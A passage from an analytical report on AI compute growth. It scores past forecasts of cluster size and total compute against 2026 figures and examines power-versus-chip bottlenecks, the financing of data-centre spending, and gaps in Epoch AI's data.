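| Pilz and colleagues | Past growth of leading systems | 0.8 million H100-equivalents, 0.8 GW | 1.5 million, 1.3 GW | Too low by about 40% to 45% |
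| Epoch AI (2024) | Power plans, packaging and memory | None (campuses of 1–5 GW by 2030) | 1.3 GW | Already within the range |
| *AI 2027* | Growth in chip output and performance | 41 million H100-equivalents in total | 53 million sold, 42 million running | Up to 23% too low |

Aschenbrenner forecast, by simple extrapolation, that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 100 million in 2030. This was right for 2024, when Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, and close for 2026. For 2028 he forecast 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW, but the largest campus that Epoch AI projects for that year, Fairwater Wisconsin, has about 2.7 GW of facility power. His forecast could still come close if companies link several campuses into one cluster. He also assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent in every year, so he probably overestimates power by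 more than compute. At the 0.48 kW per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI assumes for Shackelford County, 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 5 GW.

Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 systems that had opened since 2019 and found that, each year, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold and their power needs doubled. If those trends continued, a leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. This forecast is too low for 2026, partly because it fits one trend to both company and public systems. In their data, leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones only 1.9-fold, so the combined trend understates the growth of the companies that now own all the largest sites.

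The same forecast may be too high for 2030. Its main expected constraint was power, and even OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, is not due to be finished until 2032.

*AI 2027* did better by forecasting the total. Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. He assumed that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year and chip performance 1.35-fold. The forecast is almost exact so far if it refers to running chips, but about 23% too low if it refers to chips sold, perhaps because chip production has grown faster than he assumed. TSMC, for example, expects its packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year.

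Epoch AI's 2024 study is harder to score because its ranges for 2030 are wide. Epoch estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million), and assumed that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. On the current trend, chipmakers will have sold a total of 100 million H100-equivalents by about September 2027. The study's middle estimate of chip supply therefore looks cautious, although one company would still need access to a large share of the world's chips for such a run.

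The forecasts of the largest cluster are thus too low for 2026 but may be too high by 2028 or 2030. The largest clusters grew while developers could still find a few hundred megawatts at one site. Sites of several gigawatts need new power plants and transmission lines, which take years to build. These delays affect total AI compute less, because chips that don't fit on one campus can go to another.

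### Do the chips of 2026 match the new power?

Chip sales and data-centre construction should give similar estimates of the compute added in a given year. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, those that start in 2026 are the ones sold between October 2025 and September 2026, or about 26 million H100-equivalents on the sales trend. A B300 has a rated power of about 0.55 kW per H100-equivalent, and doubling that to cover the rest of the data centre gives 1.1 kW. At that rate, the chips would need about 29 GW of facility power.

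Goldman Sachs' figures for the United States are the best for new data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so dividing the American figures by 0.72 gives a rough worldwide total. The range for 2026 depends on whether Goldman Sachs' projection already allows for delays.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
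|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents starting to run | 10.5 million | 26 million |
| Power they need, at 1.1 kW each | 12 GW | 29 GW |
| New American data centres | 8.5 GW | 9–13.7 GW |
| Implied new data centres worldwide | 12 GW | 13–19 GW |

The power the chips need matches the power the new data centres supply in 2025, partly by coincidence, because some of those data centres are for ordinary computing. In 2026 the chips need at least 1.5 times the power the new data centres would supply. Taken literally, this means that powered buildings are much scarcer than chips.

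The real gap is probably smaller. A shortfall of 10 to 16 GW would leave 9 million to 15 million H100-equivalents in storage, and buyers with that many idle chips would be unlikely to keep ordering more. TSMC raised its revenue forecast again in October and did not report that customers had idle chips. Companies can also replace ordinary servers in older data centres with AI chips, without adding to the count of new buildings. More efficient chips would also narrow the gap. If the chips averaged about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, as Google's TPU v7 does, the same compute would need only 22 GW.

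Powered space is therefore probably the tighter limit in 2026, but not by as much as the table suggests. Hsiao also wrote that the bottleneck had moved from chips to infrastructure. The cloud companies told TSMC in January that chips were the bottleneck, though they wanted TSMC to expand. A March 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and HBM limited chip production in 2025, but this doesn't show whether buyers had enough powered space for the chips they received.

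Planned data-centre capacity for 2027 would match chip supply only if nearly all of it opened on time. Sightline Climate's figures for the United States add up to 27.8 GW under construction or announced, which implies about 39 GW worldwide. HBM production can support 34 to 40 GW a year. But if 90% of the capacity under construction and 40% of the rest opens on time, the worldwide figure falls to about 20 GW. Sightline's survey misses many projects, so the true figure should be higher, but chips would become the scarcer input only if it were nearly twice as high.

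### Who pays for the growth

All these forecasts assume companies can pay for the chips and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their budgets matter most. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending at the same rate.

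Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, because newer chips give more compute per dollar. If the same ratio holds worldwide, spending must nearly double each year for sales of compute to keep growing 2.5-fold. Arnold expects the 14 largest listed operators to spend nearly $750 billion in 2026, so their spending would have to reach about $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $2.7 trillion in 2028. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the $750 billion has nothing to do with AI, but they show why growth at this rate can't continue for many years without much higher revenue.

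In an August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute for leading AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

These companies can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic can therefore expand without buying chips itself, but only while its partners can raise the money to buy them. A study of one fast-growing customer is weak evidence that the whole industry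 can grow as fast.

Much of the money for 2028 still has to be raised. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of that year. They closed the first $35 billion in June, for a 1 GW project that Anthropic had already started. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost $700 billion.

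The fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 means companies raise less money when they sell new shares, and it may make lenders more cautious. It doesn't reduce the cash companies already have. Oracle, which was already selling new shares, is therefore more exposed than a company that can pay for its data centres from profits. Any effect would mostly come from 2028, as with new restrictions on building.

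Demand for compute shows little sign of falling. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Even with strong demand, investors can't yet know whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of new capacity in data centres opening in 2028.

### What the data miss

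The total compute in Epoch AI's site database is a poor measure of growth, because it rises as Epoch AI finds more sites. The database covered 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026, 44% in September and 46% in December. That increase in coverage would have raised the database's total about 1.8-fold in nine months even if the world's AI compute had stayed the same. The database's record sites are more reliable, because the researchers looked for the largest ones first.

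The database also cannot provide an independent check on chip sales, because Epoch AI calculates the database's coverage by dividing the compute at the sites it tracks by the total from chip sales. Scaling the database up to 100% coverage would only reproduce the sales estimate.

China is the largest gap in the data. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that it has about 10% of the compute sold since 2022, but the estimate for Huawei's chips comes from outside analysts, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its confidence intervals literally. If China had twice as much, the world total would be about 10% higher. An error of that size would matter far more for comparing China with the United States than for forecasting the total. The largest sites are easier to compare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the compute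 of Colossus 2.

The sales data cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. They will miss more of the total if other companies start using their own chips on a large scale. OpenAI could be one of them, since Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chips in 2026. The data also overcount working chips, because Epoch AI doesn't subtract those that have broken or been retired. This makes little difference while most chips are less than two years old, but it would matter more if sales slowed.

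Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would not measure how much work the chips can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models to carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold.
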